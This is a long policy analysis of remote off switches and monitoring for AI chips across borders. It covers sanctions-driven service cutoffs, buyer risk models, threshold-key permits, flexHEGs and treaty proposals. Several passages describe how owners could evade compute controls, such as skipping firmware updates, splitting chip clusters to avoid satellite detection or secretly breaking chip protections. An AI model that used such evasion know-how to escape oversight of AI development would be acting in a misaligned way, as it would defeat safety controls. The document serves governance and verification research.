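In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan later lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

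If those reports are right, the court acted against its own prosecutor because everyone there might otherwise have lost their email, and Microsoft never had to disconnect anything itself. The United States had sanctioned only the prosecutor. In October 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft, four days after the EU sanctioned the company on 18 July. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, but by then Nayara had moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider.

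In this case, an American company cut off an Indian one because of a European decision. A multinational company obeys the law wherever it does business, so a buyer may have to worry about governments other than the maker's own. The case is also awkward for the EU, because its sanctions had the effect in India that Virkkunen wants to prevent in Europe. Over the following months, several Indian ministers publicly switched to Zoho, an Indian office-software company, though new American tariffs had given them another reason to buy Indian.

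### The cases compared

| Case | Could anyone disable it remotely? | Did anyone do so? | Who held the power? | What did the buyer do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 jets | No evidence of a switch, but the jets need American parts, data and software | No | The US government | Britain and Denmark bought more; Spain declined; Canada began a review |
| ASML machines in Taiwan | Reportedly | No | ASML | TSMC kept buying |
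| Yutong buses in Norway | In theory | No known case | Yutong | Kept the buses and tightened its requirements |
| Chinese solar inverters | Yes, for Deye's; the report of hidden devices is unconfirmed | Yes, in November 2024 | Deye | Lithuania restricted remote access by Chinese makers |
| Harvesters stolen in Ukraine | Yes | Yes, in 2022 | The dealer or John Deere | The dealer benefited |
| Email at the International Criminal Court | Yes, by closing accounts | One official lost access; who decided is disputed | Microsoft, under American sanctions | Chose German software |
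| Nayara Energy's office software | Yes, by closing accounts | Yes, for about a week in July 2025 | Microsoft, after European sanctions | Sued and changed its email provider |
| Anthropic's top models | Yes, by ending access | Yes, for over two weeks in June 2026 | Anthropic, on American orders | The EU and Britain asked for access |

These cases can show how a cutoff happens and how buyers react when they learn that one is possible, but not how often companies or governments use such powers. They are included because they made the news, and a remote switch usually makes the news only when somebody uses it or finds it. Thousands of manufacturers can reach their products remotely and never disable one, which would make real cutoffs rarer than the table suggests. But a government that gave in to a private threat would have good reason to keep quiet, so some uses never become public.

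None of the confirmed cutoffs involved a secret circuit. Deye enforced a sales restriction, Microsoft and Anthropic closed access to services they ran, and the harvesters had an anti-theft lock. Secret circuits may be absent from these cases partly because they are hard to find. Still, a ministry with a limited security budget would do well to start with its contracts, cloud accounts and suppliers' connections, where the known problems have arisen.

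Buyers' responses depend partly on their relations with the supplier's government. America's allies mostly complained but kept buying American equipment, while governments that see the supplier as a rival were more willing to impose restrictions, as China did on Nvidia, Lithuania on Chinese inverters and the United States on Chinese car software. An ally has less reason to expect a deliberate cutoff and may fear that refusing American equipment would weaken the alliance. Some governments don't fit this pattern. Norway kept its Chinese buses, and the Netherlands, a close American ally, stopped an American company from buying the operator of its ID system.

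The availability of another supplier explains these decisions at least as much as fear does. Nayara found a new email provider within days, and the court could choose German office software within months of the dispute. Spain could reject the F-35 because European companies sell older types of fighter jet that it was willing to fly. TSMC can't replace ASML, and few allies could find another stealth jet. Even China still lets in some Nvidia chips for training, the task for which its own chips are weakest.

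The Gulf states fit this pattern less well, since Huawei was eager to sell to them. They, or at least Humain, gave up that alternative to get chips they considered better. The choice made them more dependent on Washington, which could then set stricter terms for the next purchase. Their wealth and their importance to American companies give them some bargaining power, but much of it comes from future orders and does little to protect the chips they have already installed.

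A health ministry that lost its email could probably switch providers within a few weeks. Replacing 10,000 AI chips would take far longer because there are few other suppliers. Like the F-35's buyers, most governments can object to this dependence but cannot end it soon.

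## When is it rational to depend on a switch that another state holds?

A government can rationally buy AI chips that it knows a foreign party could disable, provided they are much better than the alternative and a shutdown is unlikely. The risk it can accept depends on what it would lose in a shutdown and how far it can trust whoever holds the switch.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) explained how ordinary business networks can give one state power over others. Networks for money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because a new user gains most by joining the one others already use. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, grew from roughly 500 users in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

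A state with legal power over such a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Weaponised interdependence is their term for using either power to coerce others.

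A state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States and its allies could both watch banks through SWIFT and cut them off. The United States could also spy on much of the internet, but none of its institutions could make American internet companies cut off another country. The Anthropic order of June 2026 suggests that this limit has since weakened, at least for AI services.

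For AI chips, location tracking corresponds to the panopticon effect and remote disabling to the chokepoint effect. The US government already has a chokepoint over new chips because BIS can refuse export licences. An off switch would extend that power to chips a buyer has already installed.

Farrell and Newman distinguish the power that comes from controlling a hub in a network from the simpler case in which one country depends on another for a product. The health ministry faces both. Whoever holds the signing key has power over these particular chips, regardless of the rest of the market. The ministry can't easily buy from someone else because of the wider network. Even when a comparable chip exists, switching to it may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026).

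### Criticisms of the theory

Critics think people apply the idea of weaponized interdependence too widely. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, warns that commentators now call almost any economic tie a weapon, which attracts attention and inflates threats. Farrell and Newman themselves exclude the oil market, which has too many suppliers for any state to control it from a single point.

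Economic coercion also often fails. Drezner notes that American financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had not produced concessions, and that Russia got uneven results from controlling its neighbours' gas. When China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, it weakened its own leverage in the long term. This record should discourage a government from using an off switch, but failed coercion still harms the buyer, since a hospital loses its machines whether or not its government gives in.

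Farrell and Newman accept that when a state makes heavy use of its control over a hub, it drives others away. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips, seven years before it questioned Nvidia about the H20.

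Drezner also observes that many hubs became central long before any government saw how to exploit them, which put their future targets at ease. Banks, for example, joined SWIFT to send payments faster. Buyers of a chip with a legally required off switch would know the danger from the first day, so they would probably start looking for alternatives much earlier than the banks did.

### The buyer's choice

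A buyer's decision can be reduced to three quantities. Let a be the yearly advantage of the foreign chip over the best alternative, p the chance of a hostile shutdown in a given year, and L the loss if one happens. The buyer should accept the chip if:

a > p × L

Suppose the foreign chips are worth $10 million a year more to the ministry than the alternative, and a shutdown would cost it $200 million. It should accept them only if the yearly chance of a shutdown is below 5 percent, since 5 percent of 200 is 10. (These numbers, like all those in the examples below, are only illustrations.)

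The alternative may have a switch too, which matters for any country choosing between Nvidia and Huawei. If a rival supplier's chips carried a 2 percent chance of an equally harmful shutdown, the ministry could tolerate up to a 7 percent chance from the American ones.

The loss depends largely on how quickly the buyer could recover. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists switching costs, stocks and the time needed to build new capacity among the factors that determine a chokepoint's power. If the ministry spent $2 million a year on backup machines that halved its loss, its advantage would fall to $8 million and its loss to $100 million. It could then accept up to an 8 percent chance of the switch being used.

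A foreign government can also benefit from the switch without using it. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that a threat to use it forces the ministry's government into a concession worth $100 million. The expected cost is $10 million a year, which cancels the entire advantage even if the chips never stop. A buyer that counts only shutdowns will underestimate the risk.

### Why the average chance misleads

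The chance of a shutdown and the size of the loss both rise in a crisis, but the simple test treats them as unrelated. A foreign government has the most reason to stop the ministry's chips during a war or a blockade, when hospitals are full and replacements can't get through.

Suppose one year in 20 is a crisis year:

| | Calm year | Crisis year | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of years | 95% | 5% | |
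| Chance of a shutdown | 1% | 50% | 3.45% |
| Loss from a shutdown ($ million) | 150 | 1,150 | 200 |
| Expected loss per year ($ million) | 1.5 | 575 | About 30 |

The expected loss is about $30 million a year, three times the chips' $10 million advantage, and nearly all of it comes from the rare crisis years. A ministry that multiplied the average chance of a shutdown by the average loss would get only about $7 million a year and would buy the chips.

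The ministry would probably not discover the mistake from its own experience. With these numbers, the chance of ten years without a crisis is 60 percent. After a decade of reliable service, the ministry might conclude that the yearly risk was 1 percent or less.

The same calculation helps explain why America's allies have mostly kept buying its equipment. If a country expects a serious crisis with the United States only once in a hundred years, and the other assumptions stay the same, its expected loss falls to about $7 million and buying is sensible. China would have to assume a crisis is much more likely, so it and an American ally can agree on every technical fact about a chip and still reach opposite decisions.

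### The holder's commitment problem

A government that wants a switch for AI safety could promise to use it for nothing else. Before the sale, it has an incentive to make that promise because doing so attracts buyers. Once the chips are running in the buyers' hospitals and tax offices, the switch also gives the government leverage in a trade dispute or a war, which it would have to give up to keep its promise.

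Suppose the state that holds the switch would lose 300 in sales and goodwill by abusing it. If it could gain at most 50 by doing so in a tariff dispute, it will keep its promise not to. In a war it might gain 1,000, and it would probably lose the sales anyway. The promise is therefore believable in calm years but weakest in the crisis years that account for most of the buyer's risk.

No authority above the two governments can enforce a promise not to use the switch. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* examines this basic difficulty. Even a government that makes the promise sincerely can't be sure what its successor will do.

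*States Held Hostage* (Carnegie, 2014) describes a political hold-up problem, in which a state forgoes a productive investment because it would give another state the power to extract concessions. Carnegie found that membership of the World Trade Organization, which helps to enforce trade agreements, increased trade most between politically dissimilar states. It also increased investment in fixed capital, which includes data centres. These findings support the idea that mistrust was holding back useful trade and that institutions can reduce that mistrust. But a trade body takes months or years to deal with disputes, which is too slow to help a hospital whose chips have stopped working.

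In the simplest model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a dominant country runs a payment system that becomes more useful as more countries join. The other countries first decide how much to rely on it and how much to support their own systems. The dominant country then makes demands and threatens to cut off any country that refuses. It can demand so much that a user would do just as well to leave. The other countries foresee this, so they have nothing to gain from joining and all stay out. Every country ends up worse off than if none had the power to coerce.

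Clayton and colleagues describe complete separation as an extreme outcome of a deliberately simple model. In the same model, the dominant country does better by committing to take only a small share of users' gains, because users then join. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the international institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as commitment devices. A government that wants other states to accept an off switch therefore has a selfish reason to limit its own control over the switch.

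Limits on when the holder may use the switch are unusually hard to write if the switch is also meant for safety. To stop a dangerous AI system, the holder may have to act within hours, on secret evidence and its own judgement of what counts as dangerous. A government abusing the switch would want the same freedom. Requiring other states to agree first would make the holder's promise to respect the limits more believable, but would slow the response.

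The US government lifted the Anthropic order after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, which is consistent with a real safety concern. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that users in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts, and conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. If a sincere safety measure can cut off allies, a rival is unlikely to be reassured by being told that a switch is there for safety.

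### How much of the fleet the switch reaches

Buyers who don't believe the promise will look for other chips, so the switch will cover fewer machines over time. Suppose a country replaces a quarter of its AI chips each year, oldest first, and the total stays the same. Foreign chips have made up 90 percent of its purchases, and that share now drops to 30 percent. After two years, half of the country's chips date from before the change, so foreign chips make up 60 percent of the total. After four years, they make up 30 percent.

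This assumes that every foreign chip already has a switch or receives one through a firmware update. If only newly made chips have one, the share of foreign chips with a switch starts at zero.

| Years after the change | All foreign chips have a switch | Only new foreign chips have one | Only new ones have one, but buyers stay loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
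| 2 | 60% | 15% | 45% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 90% |

A hardware switch that drove buyers away as soon as it appeared would never reach more than 30 percent of the fleet. The government requiring it would lose most of its market, and at least 70 percent of the machines would keep running if it used the switch.

The foreign share would fall faster if the fleet also grew. With growth of 50 percent a year, it would fall to 60 percent after one year and about 43 percent after two. The number of foreign chips would hardly change, but domestic ones would soon outnumber them.

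Market shares in China have shifted about as much as in this example. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of data-centre AI chips at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Jensen Huang put Nvidia's share before the export controls at 95 percent, though his figure may not cover quite the same market. American bans and Chinese industrial policy caused much of the fall.

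Counting chips can also understate how much the switch controls. According to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), domestic suppliers had passed half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. A switch on Nvidia chips would therefore affect more of the work that worries AI safety researchers than Nvidia's market share suggests, at least until developers moved that work to domestic chips.

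A foreign state's leverage over a country can disappear well before the country has replaced all its foreign chips. If emergency services need 40 percent of the country's AI chips, a shutdown leaves them too few when 90 percent are foreign. Once the foreign share falls to 60 percent, the domestic chips are just enough to run those services, and the threat loses much of its force. Clayton and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model, where controlling 95 percent of an input gives a country far more power than controlling 85 percent. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a related defence, in which a country sets supply targets high enough that a rival cannot coerce it by threatening a trade crisis.

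The switch becomes less useful for safety at the same time. If a developer could use the remaining 40 percent of the chips for training, a run that takes four months on the whole fleet would take about ten months. A halt would delay a dangerous project but no longer stop it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that restricting advanced chips encourages smuggling, domestic chip industries and ways of building AI with less computing power. An off switch would create the same incentives, and it would not control any of these chips or methods.

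One country's departure can also lead others to leave. As more customers buy Huawei's chips, more programmers will write software for them, and Nvidia's advantage will shrink for everyone. If the ministry's yearly advantage fell from 10 to 6, the highest chance of a shutdown it could accept would fall from 5 percent to 3. A government that put the chance at 4 percent would then switch suppliers, even though it trusted Washington no less than before. Clayton and colleagues call this kind of spiral a "fragmentation doom loop".

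The loop would probably be slow for AI chips. Drezner notes that technologies requiring huge fixed investments are harder to displace, and few require more investment than chipmaking. Most countries can't make their own chips, and Huawei can't yet supply all of those countries.

### When dependence restrains both sides

An older school of thought, which includes the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, holds that dependence keeps the peace because trade makes conflict expensive for everyone involved. Nye applied the idea to computer networks, arguing that states with entangled economies are less likely to launch attacks that would also harm themselves. By the same reasoning, a seller would hesitate to disable a customer's chips because it would lose the customer. Drezner argues in *The Dangers of Misunderstanding Economic Interdependence* that interdependence is neither a cure-all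 nor the acute threat that many in Washington describe.

Dependence restrains the holder of a switch only if using it would hurt the holder about as much as it would help, and soon enough to affect the decision. The United States and China came close to this in June 2025. Each could hurt the other's industries, and they reached a deal in which China agreed to resume shipments of rare earths and the United States agreed to ease some of its export curbs, such as those on chip-design software. *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, presents the deal as the moment when the United States began to experience the treatment it had long given others.

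The health ministry has no rare earths. Its 10,000 chips would cost about $350 million at $35,000 each, so replacing a quarter of them each year would bring the supplier less than $90 million annually. A government in a serious dispute would readily give up that revenue. Drezner reports research finding that trade does less to prevent conflict when one side is much more dependent than the other. He also notes that a state controlling a hub loses so little by coercing others that it can do so even to allies.

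For protection, a small buyer has to rely mainly on how other customers would react. If Washington stopped the ministry's chips, dozens of governments might conclude they could be next and cancel their orders. Individual device keys weaken this protection, because they let the holder stop one ministry's machines and assure the other customers that theirs are safe.

The other customers must also be able to buy good chips elsewhere. If Nvidia's chips are the only good ones, its customers will complain but keep buying, and the state that holds the switch will lose little by abusing it. Better alternatives would make a promise of restraint more believable, but they would also let a state that feared the switch, or wanted to escape a safety halt, buy chips that have no switch.

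## Can a cross-border off switch be designed so that both sides accept it?

No published design both lets a foreign party reliably stop chips and protects the chips' owner when relations break down. Several designs come closer than a switch held by one government, mostly by giving up part of what the switch is meant to do.

A buyer such as the health ministry has four objections to a foreign off switch:

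- One government could use it alone, for its own ends.
- The mechanism could have hidden functions.
- Somebody could steal or destroy the keys.
- The chips could stop during a war or an embargo, when the ministry most needs them.

The government that wants the switch has a fifth worry, which is that buyers will escape to chips without one.

### Stop orders and lapsing permits

A foreign party can halt chips either by sending a stop order or by not renewing the chips' permits, as in offline licensing. The difference matters most when two governments stop cooperating.

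Suppose the ministry's permits last three months and the issuing country breaks off relations on 1 March. The chips will stop by the end of May, even if nobody in that country wanted to harm a hospital. Sanctions that forbid dealings with the ministry would be enough to stop them. If the chips instead ran until they received a stop order, they would keep running after the breakdown, and the ministry could disconnect them before an order arrived.

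Designers who want a switch to work against an unwilling owner choose licences that expire unless renewed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls refusing to renew a licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch. A chip can't detect whether its owner is blocking messages or the issuer has stopped sending them, so it has to respond the same way in both cases. A switch that stops a rogue AI project when renewals don't arrive would also stop a hospital's chips.

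### Checks without a switch

The simplest way to reassure the ministry is to leave out the switch. Avellar and Grunewald describe checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what, and suggest the checks could also help monitor international agreements.

Checking what a chip is doing is harder than checking where it is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a verification-only version of its design, in which an extra processor beside each AI chip would produce signed receipts for the chip's work. The processors would combine the receipts and release only a conclusion, such as that no model had used more than a certain amount of computing. To show that the chips had done no other work, the owner would prove that the receipts accounted for the data centre's whole capacity.

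This accounting has to be strict. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, the ministry's 10,000 chips could do 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, and one draft treaty would ban training runs of that size. To rule out such a run in a given month, the receipts would have to cover more than 92 percent of the operations the chips could do at that speed. A cheat could still avoid detection by spreading the run over several months.

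If the ministry stopped sending reports, its machines would keep working. Other governments could respond only with measures such as refusing to sell it more chips. A thief with a chip's key could send false reports but couldn't stop the chip. These limits benefit the buyer, but they leave foreign governments with little recourse against a state willing to accept sanctions.

The buyer would lose these advantages if permission to run depended on reporting. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warned that CNAS's operating licences could impose this condition.

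Leaving out the switch doesn't remove any hidden function the maker has put in the chip. Some checks don't depend on the chip. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audits, software records and whistleblower protection alongside hardware. Where hardware is necessary, both sides could examine it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes mutual verification of hardware and code among its options.

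### A switch in the host's hands

Alternatively, the host state could control the switch while foreigners watch. Under such an agreement, it would gather its AI chips in registered data centres, admit inspectors and shut the chips down if their use broke the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, and treats this as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubts.

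A circuit breaker has no signing key to steal and works on chips of any make. Foreign monitors could bring their own cameras and power meters and stay to confirm that the machines were off. The ministry would have to let them in, which creates a risk of spying, but nobody abroad would gain a new way to stop its work.

The main weakness is that the host can change its mind. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other states had almost four years to respond, but a state with thousands of AI chips already installed could move much faster.

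Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, recognise this problem in their draft treaty, which lets monitored chips keep running. They write that if states dismantled the chips and their supply chain instead, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling would also leave the ministry without chips.

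### Three of five signatures

With threshold keys, a permit is valid only if enough key holders have signed it. Petrie recommends this mainly to protect against theft.

In the simplest version, the chip stores five public keys and counts the valid signatures. Alternatively, a dealer can split one private key into five shares. Suppose the key is 7. The dealer picks a curve that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 2x + x², and gives each holder one point on it. For x from 1 to 5, the points are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three holders can combine their points to work out the curve and recover the key. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because every possible key has a curve that passes through their two points. Real schemes use very large numbers and let the holders sign together without assembling the key.

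If a permit needs k signatures out of n, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the chips. When a permit needs three signatures out of five, any three holders can keep the chips running by signing or stop them by refusing, but one or two holders can do neither.

If two of the five parties withdraw, the chips keep running, but every permit now needs signatures from all three remaining parties. Any one of them can then stop the chips alone, which the design was meant to prevent. Suppose each party has a 10 percent chance of failing to sign in time, independently of the others. The chance of a halt is then about 0.9 percent with five parties and 27 percent with three.

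A stop order that needs three of five signatures behaves in the opposite way.

| | Permit needs three of five | Stop order needs three of five |
|---|---|---|
| Who can force a shutdown? | Any three, by refusing | Any three, by signing |
| Who can block a shutdown? | Any three, by signing | Any three, by refusing |
| After two withdraw | Any remaining party can stop the chips | Any remaining party can prevent a stop |
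| After three withdraw | The chips stop when their permits end | Nobody can stop the chips |
| What can a thief with three keys do? | Run banned chips | Stop any chip the order reaches |

If two parties leave a permit system in which any three of five key holders can sign permits, the remaining three could repair it by dividing the same private key among five new holders, without changing the chips. The remaining three would have to destroy their old shares, because the two that left would need only one of them to sign permits again. If the designers had instead wired five separate public keys into the circuits, replacing a holder would require new chips.

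The ministry should also consider how the key holders are allied, not just how many signatures a shutdown requires. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held three of the five keys, Washington might be able to arrange a shutdown by persuading two allies. If two holders sided with Washington and two with Beijing, the fifth would decide every dispute and come under heavy pressure from both.

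A majority could also renew its own permits and refuse everyone else's. Designers could prevent this by using one common permit for all the chips, so that a government that let it lapse would halt its own machines too. But then nobody could shut down only the smuggled chips or one dangerous project.

Changing the number of signatures required replaces one risk with another. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect the ministry well if one of those states was friendly, but it would also let any of them license a dangerous project of its own. If every state had to sign, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing.

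Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility that a mutual veto might even be useful, because a state behind in AI could use it to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. But the veto would also apply to hardware that hospitals use.

Shared permits also don't help if one company still controls the firmware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), regulators' keys sign the licences, but the chip's firmware checks them, so Nvidia could bypass the check with a firmware update. The five parties would have to control firmware updates as well.

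### Rules built into the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would place a guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor would monitor everything that went in and out and, if states wanted, block work that broke agreed rules. It could, for example, pause a large training run until the model had passed a safety test.

A sealed enclosure would hold both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If somebody tried to open it, the device would erase its secret keys and perhaps destroy the AI chip. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both new chips and ways to retrofit existing ones.

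In the basic design, the processor accepts new rules only if every state in a small group has signed them. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, so that owners can't keep an outdated version. One state could then coerce the others by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, or even a single state, extend the current rules.

This would let a state cheat by agreeing to stricter rules in public while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes such cheating harder but brings back the hostage problem. A state that had secretly broken the protections on its own chips would have the most to gain, because it could refuse to sign and disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

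#### Work that no one can stop

The most useful part for the ministry would be a baseline ruleset, a list of work that the chips may always do even if all other permissions have expired. It could allow any computation on small, isolated groups of chips, and let larger groups run models that authorities had permanently approved. The ministry could then keep reading scans through a diplomatic crisis, but it would probably have to stop training new models on patient records. A retrained version of the scan-reading model might need new approval.

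Permanent approval has its own danger, because nobody could withdraw it if the model later proved harmful. Aarne and Petrie also think the baseline would be very hard to build and might be missing from early versions.

Ammann's *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a simpler idea from RAND called a fixed set, which restricts chips' network connections so that owners can't join them into large clusters. If the limit were permanent, nobody would have to renew anything. Small groups of chips could still read scans, while training the largest models would be impractical. But the ministry would lose the ability to train large models in calm years as well as in crises.

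#### Can rivals trust the hardware?

To guard against hidden functions, Aarne and Petrie propose an open design, joint development by rival states and testing of perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. With 5,000 altered devices, half as many as the ministry owns, the chance would be over 99 percent. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, which is harder than getting an altered device into the sample.

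For states that can't agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could secretly relax the rules or leak data through its own processor. But either could still stop the chip by making its processor give a wrong answer, so each would have a possible kill switch.

#### Would states keep to the agreement?

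*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that the full system it proposes could take several years to develop. It also says that states might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and that such rules could be less stable than verification alone.

Aarne and Petrie explore stability with a simple model of two rival powers. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each, and winning an unrestrained AI race be worth V. Let c be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if it doesn't. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. The agreement holds if:

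V × (1 − c) × w < 1

If the value of winning, V, is 1.5 and w is 75 percent, the agreement holds only if both powers put the chance of catastrophe above about 11 percent. If V is 2 and w is unchanged, they have to put it above 33 percent. Faster detection helps a great deal because the other side can respond before the cheater builds a lead. If that cuts w to 50 percent and V is 1.5, the agreement holds whatever the chance of catastrophe.

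Aarne and Petrie tend to favour verification because a state that caught its rival cheating could drop its own restraints at once, whereas built-in rules might hold it back while the rival pulled ahead. The model leaves out domestic politics, mistakes and third countries, so its thresholds are only rough guides. States that can make chips could also leave either arrangement gradually by producing them without the mechanism.

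### The designs against the five objections

| Design | Unilateral use | Hidden functions | Stolen or lost keys | Crisis | Escape to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | No power to stop chips | Maker's firmware remains a risk | Thief can send false reports | Chips run; reports may end | Honest buyers have little reason to leave |
| Host-held switch | Only the host can stop chips | No new chip mechanism; old risks remain | No signing key | Chips run; host may expel monitors | Host may hide chips |
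| Permit from one state | That state can stop chips | Buyer must trust the maker | Theft frees banned chips; loss stops all | Chips stop when permits end | Strong reason to leave |
| Permit from three of five | Three must refuse | Buyer must trust the maker | Thief needs three keys; chips survive the loss of two | Withdrawals may give one state a veto | Depends on how alliances divide |
| FlexHEG with binding rules | No state can change the rules alone | Joint design and inspection should help | Thief needs several states' keys | A baseline could protect basic work | Chipmaking states can leave gradually |

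The designs that best protect a hospital in a crisis are also the ones a determined government can ignore. Designers could partly address this conflict by requiring permits from several states for the largest training clusters, and using only monitoring and a host-held switch for chips that run finished models. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar division between chips for research and chips for use. The ministry's 10,000 chips both train and run models, so it would have to divide them and prove that the chips set aside for running models weren't training anything large.

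### What the treaty proposals ask for

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, most of them from 2025. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Four include kill switches, and three include offline licensing in firmware. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that monitored data centres with a final power cut would be technically sufficient, but they deliberately left out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so their judgement is little evidence of whether governments would agree to them.

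The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is one of the four with kill switches. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. The ministry would therefore have to keep all its chips in monitored facilities.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, at first with only the United States and China as members. The ministry's country would have to accept inspectors but would have no seat on the council unless the two powers let it in. Scher and colleagues expect security and access to AI infrastructure to attract such countries, and mention sanctions for those that need more persuading. Because they expect Washington and Beijing to suspect each other of hiding chips, they start with physical inspection rather than remote checks,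 which an owner could defeat by not updating the firmware. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" in which a central authority would renew permits, and it names forged licences as a key risk. A government that needed those permits would worry more about who sat on the authority and whether it could appeal the authority's decisions.

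Any of these treaties would also require finding the chips that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that authorities must know where hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, the researchers attributed about 1.1 million to China in general. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

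Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s. A government could avoid such detection by splitting a collection of chips as large as the ministry's among several ordinary buildings.

### Chinese views

Chinese officials have said little in public about shared control of AI chips, and none seems to have endorsed a jointly held off switch. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should remain under human control. It also says that countries supplying AI products abroad should respect their customers' sovereignty, and it opposes unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. A switch held by Washington would be hard to reconcile with those last two positions. A switch that needed Beijing's consent might be easier to reconcile with them, but the initiative does not discuss one.

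Some Chinese scholars have gone further on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the Chinese international relations scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, examines how far the two countries could cooperate on it. The paper presents verification as a way for each country to be more confident that others are keeping shared safety commitments. Checks without an off switch could serve that purpose. Its authors don't speak for the Chinese government, but their work shows that Chinese and foreign experts can discuss the subject.

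Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal to slow AI that keeps China permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also strengthen China's fear that the United States would use any control over its chips as leverage.

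The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than a cross-border off switch. In September 2026 the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

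In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. Nothing the two governments have announced would let either inspect the other's AI chips, and a shared off switch would require far more trust than inspections would.
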